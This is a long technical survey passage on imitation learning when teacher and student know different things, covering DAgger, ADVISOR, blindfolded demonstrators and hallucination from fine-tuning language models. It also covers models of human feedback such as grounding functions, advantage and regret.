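The model is more confident in machine 3 after losing on it, so it will probably play that machine again. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds with this mistake, and in two of them the model got stuck on a poor machine. In three runs without the mistake, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end. Six runs are only an illustration, but we can see from the arithmetic why the model gets stuck.

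Language models can make the same error. They learn from text by people who knew things the text doesn't mention, and when they produce each word, they treat their own earlier words as if such a person had written them. An agent that makes up a six-digit login code may then continue as though it had read the code on a phone. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew, and large when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't gather more.

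A fixed set of recordings isn't enough to remove the error. The model needs a teacher who can tell it what to do after its own actions, including wrong ones. If the expert in a recording opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the rest of the recording no longer applies. The model also can't switch to another recording in which the expert opened box 2, because the prize was in a different place in that game. Ortega and colleagues described learning to act from recordings alone as an open problem when the expert's hidden knowledge matters.

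### Hidden factors that the expert doesn't see either

In all these cases the expert knows the hidden fact or responds to it. Recorded actions may also reflect things that the expert never knew. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use airline tickets as an example. Pricing experts set a profit margin based on holidays and events, which the data don't include. The final price also contains operating costs, which go up and down without the experts knowing at the time. The recorded action is therefore

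price = expert's decision + noise.

A learner should try to infer the holidays from past data, but it shouldn't copy the effects of the costs. Behavioral cloning can't separate the effects of holidays from those of costs. If a rise in fuel costs raised prices and also reduced recorded sales, a cloned policy could learn to raise prices when sales fall, which no expert intended.

Shao and colleagues assume that costs more than k steps apart are unrelated. Data from at least k steps ago can then help predict the present situation but contain no information about the present costs. Their method looks for a policy π whose errors these older data can't predict:

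average of (aₜ − π(hₜ)), given hₜ₋ₖ, = 0

Here aₜ is the recorded action at step t, and hₜ is everything recorded up to that point. They also proved a limit on how much worse than the expert the resulting policy can be over T steps:

gap ≤ T² · (c · ε · ν + 2δ)

Here ε is the error left after training, c measures how much the noise disturbs the task, and ν measures how poorly the older data predict the present. The most important term is δ, which measures how much of the expert's knowledge the learner can't recover from the past. Even with perfect training, 2δT² remains.

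They tested the method on simulated ticket sales and on three simulated walking robots whose target speed only the expert knew. A method that dealt with the noise but ignored the expert's extra knowledge did moderately well. One that used past data to infer the expert's knowledge but ignored the noise did little better than acting at random on the ticket task. The new method did best, but its advantage on the ticket task had nearly disappeared when k reached 20, because data that old are only weakly related to the present. The user also has to choose k, and generally can't tell from the data whether the choice is right.

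Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) allow a hidden factor to influence actions over several steps and test which past variables are safe to use.

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) is about a learner that observes what the expert responds to only through unreliable measurements. Doctors respond to how ill a patient is, but the records contain vital signs from instruments that differ between hospitals. A learner trained in one hospital may therefore make systematic mistakes in another, and more records from the first hospital won't correct them. Bo and Ghassami propose that the learner instead predict the action doctors would choose most often, across all patients, if the reliably recorded part of their state had a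 given value. That action doesn't depend on the instruments, so the prediction is more reliable when they change. But it averages over the hidden conditions, so it may be wrong for a patient whose illness is unusual.

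## Ways to close the information gap in demonstrations

If a robot clears away soup because it could not tell that the guest was coming back, the simplest remedy is to tell it. Meher and colleagues measured the effect of such help in their object-search task, where the teacher searched differently when it had few steps left. They trained one student on recordings that mostly included a written countdown and another on the same recordings without it. With 2,000 steps each, the first student found 72.7 percent of the objects and the second found 63.5 percent.

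But people who record demonstrations may not realize that a fact matters, and when the robot works alone there may be nobody to supply it. Other remedies change how the robot learns or how people demonstrate.

### Remembering earlier observations

A fact missing from the current camera image may have been visible earlier. If the camera recorded the guest leaving mid-meal to answer the door, a robot that remembers this can treat the guest's bowl differently from the bowl of someone who has finished eating.

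*RAIL* (2026) gives a condition under which imitation leaves no gap:

A ⊥ O(teacher) | O(student)

Here A is the teacher's action, and O is what the teacher or student observes. Once we know what the student observes, also knowing what the teacher observes must not help us predict the teacher's action. Memory helps by extending O(student) from the current image to everything the student has observed so far. If this history determines every fact the teacher acted on, the student can copy the teacher exactly. Otherwise, the student still learns an average of the teacher's actions, but over fewer possibilities than it would without memory.

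Engineers usually add memory with a recurrent network, which keeps a list of numbers m and updates it at every step:

mₜ = g(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

The policy chooses its next action from mₜ. Behavioral cloning trains g together with the rest of the policy, so nobody has to specify what the robot should remember.

Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, using a robot arm that pushes objects around a crowded table until it has room to grasp one of them. The arm often blocks the camera while the objects are still moving. The teacher, a computer program, receives the position of every object. The student receives the positions of the visible objects, the time since each hidden one was last visible, and part of a plan that the teacher made before the arm started moving. In 511 simulated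 scenes, students with a recurrent network succeeded 90.7 percent of the time, compared with 85.8 percent for students without one. Both kinds of student had the plan, so the difference measures only the benefit of adding the network.

A policy with memory still can't recover facts its sensors never picked up, and it may make poor use of those they did. Meher and colleagues gave their student policies a video history of their search, but with 800 steps or more, over 90 percent of the best student's forward moves crossed ground it had already covered. A policy that remembers its own actions can also mistake them for evidence of what the teacher knew, the self-delusion Ortega and colleagues described.

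### Labeling the situations that the student reaches

An informed teacher rarely demonstrates how to recover from a mistake. In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell introduced an algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") that collects the missing examples. Boyalakuntla and colleagues used it as follows:

1. A student trains by behavioral cloning on the teacher's own runs, with each action paired with what the student would have observed.
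2. The student performs the task. At each step, the teacher gives the action it would take, but the robot carries out the student's choice.
3. The software adds the new pairs to the old ones, and a new student trains on all of them. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.

The source of the labels mattered more than their number. Students succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when trained on 26,373 labels from the teacher's runs, and 87.8 percent of the time when the same number of labels came from situations that students had reached. Increasing the number of labels from the teacher's runs to 111,555 raised success only to 78.8 percent.

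On a real robot, the student succeeded in 36 of 40 trials and the teacher in 38. The teacher needed a complete view of the table, so the robot had to pull its arm out of the way about 17 times per trial. The teacher's trials averaged 193 seconds, compared with 67 for the student's.

DAgger needs a teacher who can respond to any situation the student gets into. A program can do this easily, but a person who needed five seconds per label would take about 155 hours to supply 111,555 of them.

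The labels also still depend on what the teacher knows. In the lighthouse corridor, DAgger would teach a student to turn around at the empty end, but not to search steadily before it gets there. Weihs and colleagues tested imitation methods, including DAgger, on the game of four doors, and these methods lost points on average. DAgger probably worked well on the crowded table because the student started with a complete view and lost sight of objects only temporarily.

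### Switching between imitation and trial and error

If the student can practice and receive a reward, it doesn't have to imitate the teacher everywhere. Weihs and colleagues developed a method called ADVISOR, from "adaptive insubordination", that follows the teacher only where the student has enough information to do so:

1. The student's network has two outputs. The main output chooses actions, while an auxiliary output only learns to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations.
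2. In each situation s, the method measures the distance d(s) between the auxiliary prediction and the teacher's actual choice.
3. It turns this distance into a weight, w(s) = e^(−α · d(s)), where α sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. The main output trains to minimize

w(s) × (imitation penalty) + (1 − w(s)) × (reinforcement learning penalty).

With the researchers' distance measure and a teacher who always takes one definite action, w(s) is the probability that the auxiliary output gave to that action, raised to the power α. If α is 5, a probability of 0.95 gives a weight of 0.77, and the student mostly imitates the teacher. With four doors, the best possible prediction gives the right door a probability of only 1/3, so the weight falls to 0.004 and the student learns almost entirely from its own rewards.

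Methods based on ADVISOR earned 1 per round in this game, the best that a player without the teacher's knowledge can do. Reinforcement learning alone earned 0, and other ways of combining it with imitation lost a little. In a more realistic task, navigating to a given position in a simulated home, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2 percent of the time, compared with 79.0 percent for reinforcement learning and 76.7 percent for imitation. But when the student had to find a certain kind of object, ADVISOR succeeded about twice as often as reinforcement learning after a tenth of the training (22.7 against 11.1 percent) and slightly less often at the end (29.9 against 31.6 percent).

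The soup example shows a weakness in the basic formula. The owner clears the half-finished bowl three times out of four, so the auxiliary output gives clearing it a probability of 0.75 and leaving it 0.25. With α at 5, the weight is 0.24 when the owner clears the bowl and 0.001 when the owner leaves it. The remaining imitation therefore pushes the robot almost entirely toward clearing. Weihs and colleagues describe distance measures that cover all the situations a student can't tell apart. These measures would give both cases the same weight.

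ADVISOR also needs someone or something to score the student's attempts. A simulator can easily do this thousands of times. In a real kitchen, the robot would have to take soup away from some guests before it learned that this was a mistake.

### Putting a price on exploration

Sometimes the learner has demonstrations but no reward. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot that learns to pick fruit by watching people. People squeeze a piece of fruit and leave it on the branch if it feels hard. A robot without a sense of touch could look at the fruit from all sides instead, but people don't demonstrate this because they can rely on touch.

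They adapt a classic problem to study such cases. Gold worth 10 lies behind one of two doors, and a tiger that costs 100 waits behind the other. Listening at the doors costs 1 and gives a clue to where the tiger is. The expert knows where it is and never listens, so an imitator opens a door at random and gets (10 − 100) / 2 = −45 on average. If hearing is perfect, a player who listens once gets 10 − 1 = 9. (These figures leave out a small discount for later rewards.)

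Their method has three stages:

1. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from the demonstrations, allowing for the fact that the tiger was in different places. It can infer that gold is good and the tiger is bad, but it gets no evidence about listening.
2. The designer lists the situations in which the learner may explore and gives them a reward of k times the highest reward. The designer can also supply a range of likely values for k instead of a single one.
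3. In a simulator, the learner finds a policy that does as well as possible on average, given its uncertainty about the hidden fact. It updates this uncertainty with each new observation.

For the third stage, suppose hearing is right 85 percent of the time. After one sound from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, so opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second sound from the left raises the probability to 0.97 and the expected reward to 6.7. A good policy therefore listens more than once, even though no expert listened in the demonstrations.

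With perfect hearing, listening once is better than guessing if 10k + 10 > −45, which means k > −5.5. If the designer penalizes listening more than that, the learner goes back to opening doors at random. If k is 1, listening is as rewarding as finding the gold, and in the experiments the learner never stopped listening. In a larger maze with the same problem, middle values of k led to about as much listening as a hand-written reward function.

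This replaces the missing reward with the designer's judgment, which is reasonable if the designer can foresee what exploring will involve. The owner of a kitchen robot would have to anticipate that the robot might ask the guest, and decide how much bother a question is worth. The method also needs a simulator in which the hidden fact varies as it does in reality. Vuorio and colleagues tested it only in small artificial worlds and gave the learner the correct formula for updating its beliefs.

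### Hiding information from the demonstrator

If experts never explore because they know too much, we could withhold some information from them. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues did this with human demonstrators in video games and on a real robot in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025).

In one game, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. Ordinary demonstrators could see the whole maze from above and took the shortest path, which averaged 28.6 steps. "Blindfolded" demonstrators could see only the mouse's immediate surroundings, so they had to search, and averaged 51.6 steps. The researchers trained a separate policy on each group's demonstrations, using 2,000 demonstrations from 100 mazes for each. On unseen mazes, the policy cloned from ordinary demonstrators scored 3.35 out of 10, while the one cloned from blindfolded demonstrators scored 6.37.

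The blindfolded demonstrations were longer, so they contained more data. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers trained another policy on 4,608 ordinary demonstrations, which had slightly more steps in total than the blindfolded ones. This policy scored only 3.65.

In the robot experiment, people steered an arm to insert a peg into a hole of the same shape. The arm started 10 centimeters above the hole, turned by a random angle. The demonstrators watched through two cameras on its wrist. For the blindfolded group, software covered the hole in the live picture, so they had to try the peg at different angles until it went in.

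The researchers then varied how they hid the hole. Some demonstrators saw the whole picture through random noise instead of a mask. Each policy trained on square and star-shaped pegs and then had to insert two new shapes as well:

| What the demonstrators saw | Their own success | Robot: square | Robot: star | Robot: plus (new) | Robot: ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
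| Moderate noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Strong noise | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Very strong noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Hiding the hole raised success on the new shapes from about one attempt in five to nearly every attempt. Moderate noise worked almost as well, so the method doesn't depend on knowing exactly what to hide. With very strong noise, the demonstrators often failed, and the robot did worse on both familiar shapes than with a clear picture.

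The difference between masked and clear demonstrations is too large to be chance, but part of it may come from the amount of data. Masked demonstrations of the square and star took about two and a half times as many steps as clear ones, and the researchers report a comparison with equal numbers of steps only for the maze.

### What the bound on I/m means

Zisselman and colleagues also proved a limit on how much worse a clone can be than the best policy for each task, on average over all tasks, including new ones. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it is

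R · H · ( E + O + √(I · |A| · log(|A|/δ) / m) + log(|Π| · m/δ) / n ).

Most of these symbols stand for familiar quantities:

- R is the highest possible return and H the number of steps in a task.
- E measures how often the demonstrator's actions differ from the best ones, and O how often the clone fails to fit the recordings.
- |A| is the number of possible actions, and |Π| the number of policies that the clone could represent.
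- m is the number of tasks that people demonstrated, and n the number of demonstrations of each.
- The limit holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ.

The new quantity, I, is the information about the particular task that the demonstrator can use when choosing actions. Suppose a hole can have 16 equally likely orientations. A demonstrator who can see the orientation has 4 bits of information, and one who knows only which half of the 16 it belongs to has 1 bit. Reducing I from 4 to 1 halves the square root. Demonstrating four times as many tasks would also halve it, so hiding information from the demonstrator can substitute for demonstrating more tasks.

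Hiding information from the demonstrator may increase E. If only eventual success counts, E can stay at zero when the demonstrator searches for a while and then succeeds. But if the demonstrator starts to fail, as with very strong noise, E rises and can outweigh the gain from hiding information.

The proof assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way given the same history and has finitely many possible actions. The game meets the second condition, but the robot arm can move by any amount in six directions, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the peg experiment. Lowering the upper limit also doesn't guarantee better performance. The blindfolded demonstrators find out the hole's orientation as they try different angles, so the mask both reduces and delays their information about the task. The theorem plausibly explains the results, but the experiments are better evidence that the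 method works.

### Less information than the learner

The software masked the demonstrators' live picture but not the recordings, so the robot could see the hole that its demonstrators could not. This is the reverse of the usual information gap. The blindfolded demonstrators' view matched the robot's less closely than the ordinary demonstrators' view did, so the experiment doesn't support giving teacher and student equal views.

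The robot gained a record of how to search. A demonstrator who sees a star-shaped hole turns the peg straight to the right angle, and a robot that copies this has to work out the angle of every new hole from a picture. With only two shapes to learn from, it can't do this reliably for an ellipse. But turning the peg until it slips in works for any shape. The same explanation fits the result of Meher and colleagues, whose most successful student learned from a teacher that had to look into rooms to find out what they contained.

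In the kitchen example, we could keep the owner from knowing whether the guest is coming back. The owner would then look into the hall or ask before touching the bowl, and the recordings would contain an action the robot can copy. But someone has to choose what to hide for each task. Zisselman and colleagues point out that hiding too little gives the demonstrator no reason to explore, while hiding too much may lead to nearly random behavior.

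### Copied answers and guessing in language models

Developers often train chatbots on questions with answers that people wrote. The writers may know or look up facts that the model has not learned, and the finished answers don't show this. Leo Gao's 2021 post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* explained why this should lead to guessing. As with the soup, the best imitation is an average over the facts that the learner lacks. A model that samples an answer from this average picks one of the possible facts at random, in proportion to its probability, and states it as if it were known. If ten birth years seem equally likely for a minor composer, the best imitation of a well-informed writer states one of them without hesitation and is right one time in ten.

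Gao added that the gap can also be a difference in ability rather than a missing fact. A model that copies how often its demonstrators used a calculator will use it too rarely if it is worse at mental arithmetic than they are, and too often if it is better.

John Schulman, then at OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 lecture, and Goldberg (2023) restated it in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Training a model on the correct answer teaches it to use what it has learned if it already knows the fact, but may teach it to make up something plausible if it doesn't. Developers can't easily avoid this because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Goldberg pointed out that the problem also affects developers who train one model on another's answers. The model being trained may even learn to reply "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

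Goldberg concluded that models need reinforcement learning, in which invented answers eventually receive low scores. A reader objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT study, models trained only on demonstrations made up facts less often than models that were then trained with human feedback. This seriously challenges the claim that feedback solves the problem in practice, but it doesn't refute the argument about copying, because a rater who can't check an answer may reward a confident guess.

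Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument about copying on PaLM 2-S, a Google language model. They asked the model each question 170 times, with varying examples and some randomness, and counted the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then trained the model on equal-sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts.

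The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when performance on separate questions was at its best, the unknown facts did almost no harm, since the model had learned few of them. With longer training, the harm grew steadily. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy on new questions = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to reproduce, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown and the model has learned only the known half, the predicted accuracy is 40.6 percent. It drops to 36.4 percent once the model has learned the unknown half too. A similar formula held for kinds of questions not in the training set.

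The study shows that learning unknown facts this way makes a model less accurate, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to guess. After long training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 56 percent of the questions it had reliably answered before. It may have picked up a habit of inventing answers, or the training may have interfered with facts it had learned earlier. The researchers also tested only one model, with short factual questions.

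*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes evidence for both explanations. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a model is given an unfamiliar question, its answer resembles those it learned to give to unfamiliar questions in training, as the guessing hypothesis predicts. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that newly learned answers become more likely even where they are irrelevant, which looks more like interference between facts.

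Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right, compared with 43.0 percent when it answered everything. Wrong answers fell from 57 to 22 percent of all questions. Correct answers also fell, from 43 to 36 percent, because the model declined some questions it would have answered correctly.

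Whether this is an improvement depends on how we score it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that most tests of language models encourage guessing because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who try to raise their models' scores on such tests will favor models that guess, even if no model ever copied an answer from a better-informed person. We therefore can't tell from how often a model guesses, by itself, whether the cause is the scoring or the copying.

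Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model a threshold t in tests and subtracting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average and one with a 90 percent chance gains 0.6.

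## What a piece of human feedback refers to

When a robot's owner watches it clear the table and says "bad", the robot can't learn from the remark without an assumption about which events the owner means and what the owner is comparing them with. By contrast, when a test of a language model takes off 3 points for a wrong answer, the test's designers have decided in advance what the score means.

### The grounding function

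Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a general way to state such assumptions. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice among options. Each option stands for a course of events, and people are more likely to choose an option if its events have a higher return:

P(c | r, C) = e^(β · E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ e^(β · E[r(ψ(c′))]), summed over every option c′ in C

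- C is the set of options, and c is the one the person chose.
- ψ is the grounding function. It maps an option to a course of events, or to several with a probability for each.
- r gives the return of a whole course of events, and E is the average over the events that the option stands for.
- β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At 0 the choice is random, and at very high values the person always picks the best one.

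For two clips and a β of 1, this is the familiar logistic model. Jeon and colleagues extend it to feedback whose options and events are less obvious:

| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could give the robot's arm | The planned movement, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
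| Spoken instruction | Everything the person might have said | All courses of events that fit the words, with equal probability |
| "Off" button | Pressing it or leaving it alone | If pressed, what the robot has done so far, followed by standing still; if not, the planned movement |

A grounding function can add a lot to the raw signal from a correction. Suppose the owner lifts the arm by 4 centimeters halfway through an eight-step movement. If the designer measures smoothness by the squared differences between neighboring shifts, the smoothest change raises the nine positions by 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 centimeters. The robot then learns from a whole new movement, although the owner touched the arm only once. This is sensible if the owner wants the arm to stay higher over the table, but not if the owner was only lifting it over a glass.

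The set of options matters too. "Don't spill the soup" fits both carrying the bowl carefully and not moving at all, but an owner who wanted the robot to stand still could have said "stop". Suppose the outcome the owner wants has a return of 1 and the other has a return of 0. If both wishes are equally likely at the start, β is 1, and these are the only two instructions, the formula gives a 62 percent probability that an owner who says "Don't spill the soup" wants the robot to carry the bowl. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the risk that the designer may wrongly guess options nobody listed.

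The "off" button shows most clearly that the grounding is the designer's assumption. The owner presses it while the robot is carrying soup. Before the press, the robot assigns equal probability to two outcomes of finishing the movement: a safe delivery, with a return of 2, and a spill, with a return of −2. Standing still has a return of 0. With β at 1, the owner would press the button with probability 0.12 if all was well and 0.88 if the soup was about to spill. After the press, the robot should therefore assign a probability of 0.88 to its having been about to spill the soup.

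But perhaps the owner wanted to take over. If "off" stands for the owner finishing the job by hand, with a return of 3, the two probabilities become 0.73 and 0.99, and the robot should be only 58 percent confident. The button press is the same in both cases, so it can't show which grounding is right.

Designers also differ on what a demonstration refers to. Jeon and colleagues ground it in the whole course of events, while *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), using the same framework, grounds it in individual situation-action pairs. A grounding function therefore builds an answer to the grounding problem into the learner, which does not check whether that answer is true.

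### "Bad" compared with what?

Suppose an attempt at clearing the table scores between 0 and 10, where 0 is the score for doing nothing. A robot usually scores 8, but this time it scores 6, and its owner says "bad". If the robot treats this as a negative reward, it wrongly learns that the attempt was worse than doing nothing, and it may even learn to leave the table alone. The remark is correct as a comparison with the robot's usual performance, since 6 − 8 = −2. If the robot usually scored 3, the same attempt would deserve a "good", since 6 − 3 = 3.

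Jeon and colleagues build this comparison into their grounding. "Good" stands for what the robot did and "bad" stands for what the person had expected it to do. If β is 1, an owner who expected an 8 would say "bad" to a 6 about 88 percent of the time.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people do judge a learner against its earlier behavior. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50, for a mild electric shock, and 50, for praise and treats. The dog's behavior was programmed. It took one of three routes in its first two walks, but always made a safe detour in the third. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that third walk:

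| Route in the first two walks | Mean feedback on the same step of the third walk |
|---|---|
| Straight through the green squares | 9.8 |
| Safe detour | −18.3 |
| Shortest safe route | −10.8 |

People rewarded the step if it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. The trainers also knew in advance whether the dog was supposed to be "bad", "alright" or "good", which may have strengthened the effect. Still, a learner that assumes every action has a fixed score can't account for these ratings.

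MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback approximates a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of action a in situation s is Q(s, a) − V(s). Q(s, a) is the expected return if the learner takes a in s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy in s as well. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 2, 5 and 8. If the learner nearly always chooses the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 3. Once it nearly always chooses the best, the middle one has an advantage of about −3. A teacher whose feedback reflects advantage can therefore praise an action early in training and criticize it later without changing the goal.

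The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that makes the same detour for the third time is doing what its policy predicts, so the advantage is 0, but these dogs received the most negative feedback on average. The trainers were probably also comparing the detour with the shorter route they wanted the dog to take.

The researchers built COACH, a learning method that makes the latest actions more or less likely in proportion to the feedback. One of them used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviors involving a ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, which treats feedback as a score for the action, the robot learned only the three simplest.

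In one test, TAMER became less likely to repeat an action after praise for it. The trainer had given the robot many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, then rewarded it for moving forward near the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it then moved forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still. With COACH, any praise makes the action more likely. The trainer in these trials knew the method, so the trials are weak evidence of how well other people could use it.

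### Summed reward or regret

People who compare two clips may also judge more than the rewards within them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example much like this one. A robot is five steps from a basket, and every step has a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps toward the basket, and in the other, two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, but almost anyone would prefer the one in which the robot gets closer.

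Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge by regret, which measures how far the behavior falls short of the best possible. If chance plays no part,

regret = V*(start) − (summed reward + V*(end)),

where V* is the highest return available from a state. In the example, V* is −5 at the start. It is −3 after two steps toward the basket and −7 after two steps away. The regrets are therefore −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting this difference of 4 into the logistic formula predicts that people will choose the better clip 98 percent of the time.

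The researchers taught people a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most moves lost a small amount. Fifty people who had understood the game then made 1,812 choices between pairs of clips. Guessing gives the choice a person actually made a probability of 50 percent. The summed-reward model typically gave it 54 percent and the regret model 57 percent (average log losses of 0.69, 0.62 and 0.57). The regret model therefore describes people better, but it leaves most of the variation in their choices unexplained.

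When there were few choices to learn from, rewards learned with the regret model also led to nearly optimal driving more often than rewards learned with the other model. With enough data, both models worked well.

A mathematical argument also favors regret. Suppose the learner adds 2 to the reward for every step, so that a reward of −1 becomes +1. The summed-reward model makes the same predictions for clips of equal length, but a robot that follows the new rewards will avoid the basket to keep collecting reward. Knox and colleagues proved that choices based on regret don't have this problem. If every possible comparison is made infinitely often, these choices determine which actions are best, because only the best behavior has zero regret.

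For another example, suppose a robot can play safe for 0 points or take a gamble with equal chances of winning w points and losing 10. People who judge only by results, and never make mistakes, will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether w is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if w is more than 10. People who judge by regret will prefer the safe choice when w is 9, even if the gamble happened to win.

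### Choices made from false beliefs

The regret model assumes that people can recognize the best behavior. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows that a learner may draw the wrong conclusion if they can't. In a small version of the paper's example, a robot stands on the second of six squares in a row, and the treasure is on the sixth. Each step reduces the reward by 1. A person compares two clips, one of the robot taking a step to the left and one of it taking two steps to the right. If the person wrongly believes that stepping off the left end of the row puts the robot on the sixth square, they will prefer the first clip. A learner that assumes this person knows the real layout will infer that there is something valuable on the left.

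Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its bootstrapped return:

score = summed reward + V(last state)

V is the return the person expects from there on, rightly or wrongly. If we leave out the reward for the treasure, the clip of the robot going left scores −1 − 1 = −2, because the person thinks the treasure is one step away. The other clip scores −2 − 2 = −4. The learner can therefore attribute the choice to a false belief rather than a strange goal.

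The learner needs varied comparisons to separate beliefs from goals. If both clips end in the same state, V is equal for both and cancels out, so the choice depends only on the rewards. Marklund and Van Roy proved that a reward function and a V that together reproduce all of a person's preferences between clips will also yield the right goals, given two assumptions. The person's preferences about complete futures must be expressible as rewards, and the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first to the one they imagine following the second.

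They tested the method on a 25-square grid with two simulated people who had the same goal, one of whom believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls. The method recovered the same rewards from both, but needed about 15,000 choices from each to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Showing only clips with the same ending made learning faster. The simulated people followed the formula exactly, which real people may not. The method also assumes that the person correctly sees what happens within the clip.

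*SP3O* (2026) describes another compromise, a preference model between summed reward and regret that requires the evaluator to know less about how the environment works.

### Features missing from the robot's representation

A person with accurate beliefs may still judge by something that the robot doesn't represent. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, give the example of carrying a mug of coffee, where people may care about the angle of the mug and its distance from their belongings. The person's feedback is about these features, but the robot interprets it as if it were about its own. Bobu and colleagues define the mismatch between the two, in slightly rearranged form, as

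min over F of Σ |F · φ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)|² + λ · n

Here o_H and o_R are what the human and robot observe of the same situation, and φ_H and φ_R extract the features that each of them uses. F is a set of weights for reconstructing the human's features from the robot's, and the sum covers all situations. The last term adds a penalty λ for each of the robot's n features, since unnecessary features can lead the robot to learn from coincidences.

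Suppose the owner slows the arm down whenever it carries a full bowl, and the robot represents speed and color but not fullness. If full and empty bowls come in the same colors, the corrections will seem random to the robot. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, no reward function fits well, so the best estimate of β is close to 0. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) describes methods that use such low confidence as a sign of a missing feature. But a careless teacher would also produce a low estimate. The robot could distinguish the two cases by repeating the same situation several times, since only a careless teacher's corrections should vary.

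This check fails if all the full bowls happen to be blue, because the robot can then explain every correction by color. It will confidently carry empty blue bowls slowly. The 2022 paper calls this an even more fundamental problem and suggests that robots need broad and diverse human input. In this example, a full white bowl would expose the mistake.

Once someone notices that a feature is missing, the most direct remedy is to have people label it, for example by marking how full the bowl is in many images, and train a network to predict the labels. This can work only if the robot's sensors capture the information. Bobu and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily complex feature may need a great many labels. From a review of over 100 papers, they conclude that better structured representations improve performance but always require more human effort.

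### Changing the question or training the person

In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, a robot that could choose which feedback to request did best by asking for demonstrations while it knew little about the reward, then comparisons to refine its estimate. They also suggest that robots learn from which kind of feedback a person chooses to give. An owner who presses "off" has chosen not to correct the arm or say anything, which may mean that the danger was urgent.

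Instead of finding a model that fits people, one can also help people fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game and compared each group with people who received no such help:

| What the researchers did | People per group | Shift toward summed reward | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
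| Displayed the summed reward or regret of each clip | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Taught it in one game and tested people in another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Only changed the question | 9 | Small | Not statistically significant |

Displaying the numbers is impractical outside an experiment, because it requires already knowing the reward function that the machine is supposed to learn. Teaching people is practical but tiring. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game was too much for their participants. Even without training, people were closer to the regret model than trained people were to the summed-reward model, so there was less room for improvement.

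In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people toward summed reward. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" was meant to move them toward regret but had little effect. In a version of the game with chance events, a question meant to elicit a different kind of judgment moved people significantly toward regret.

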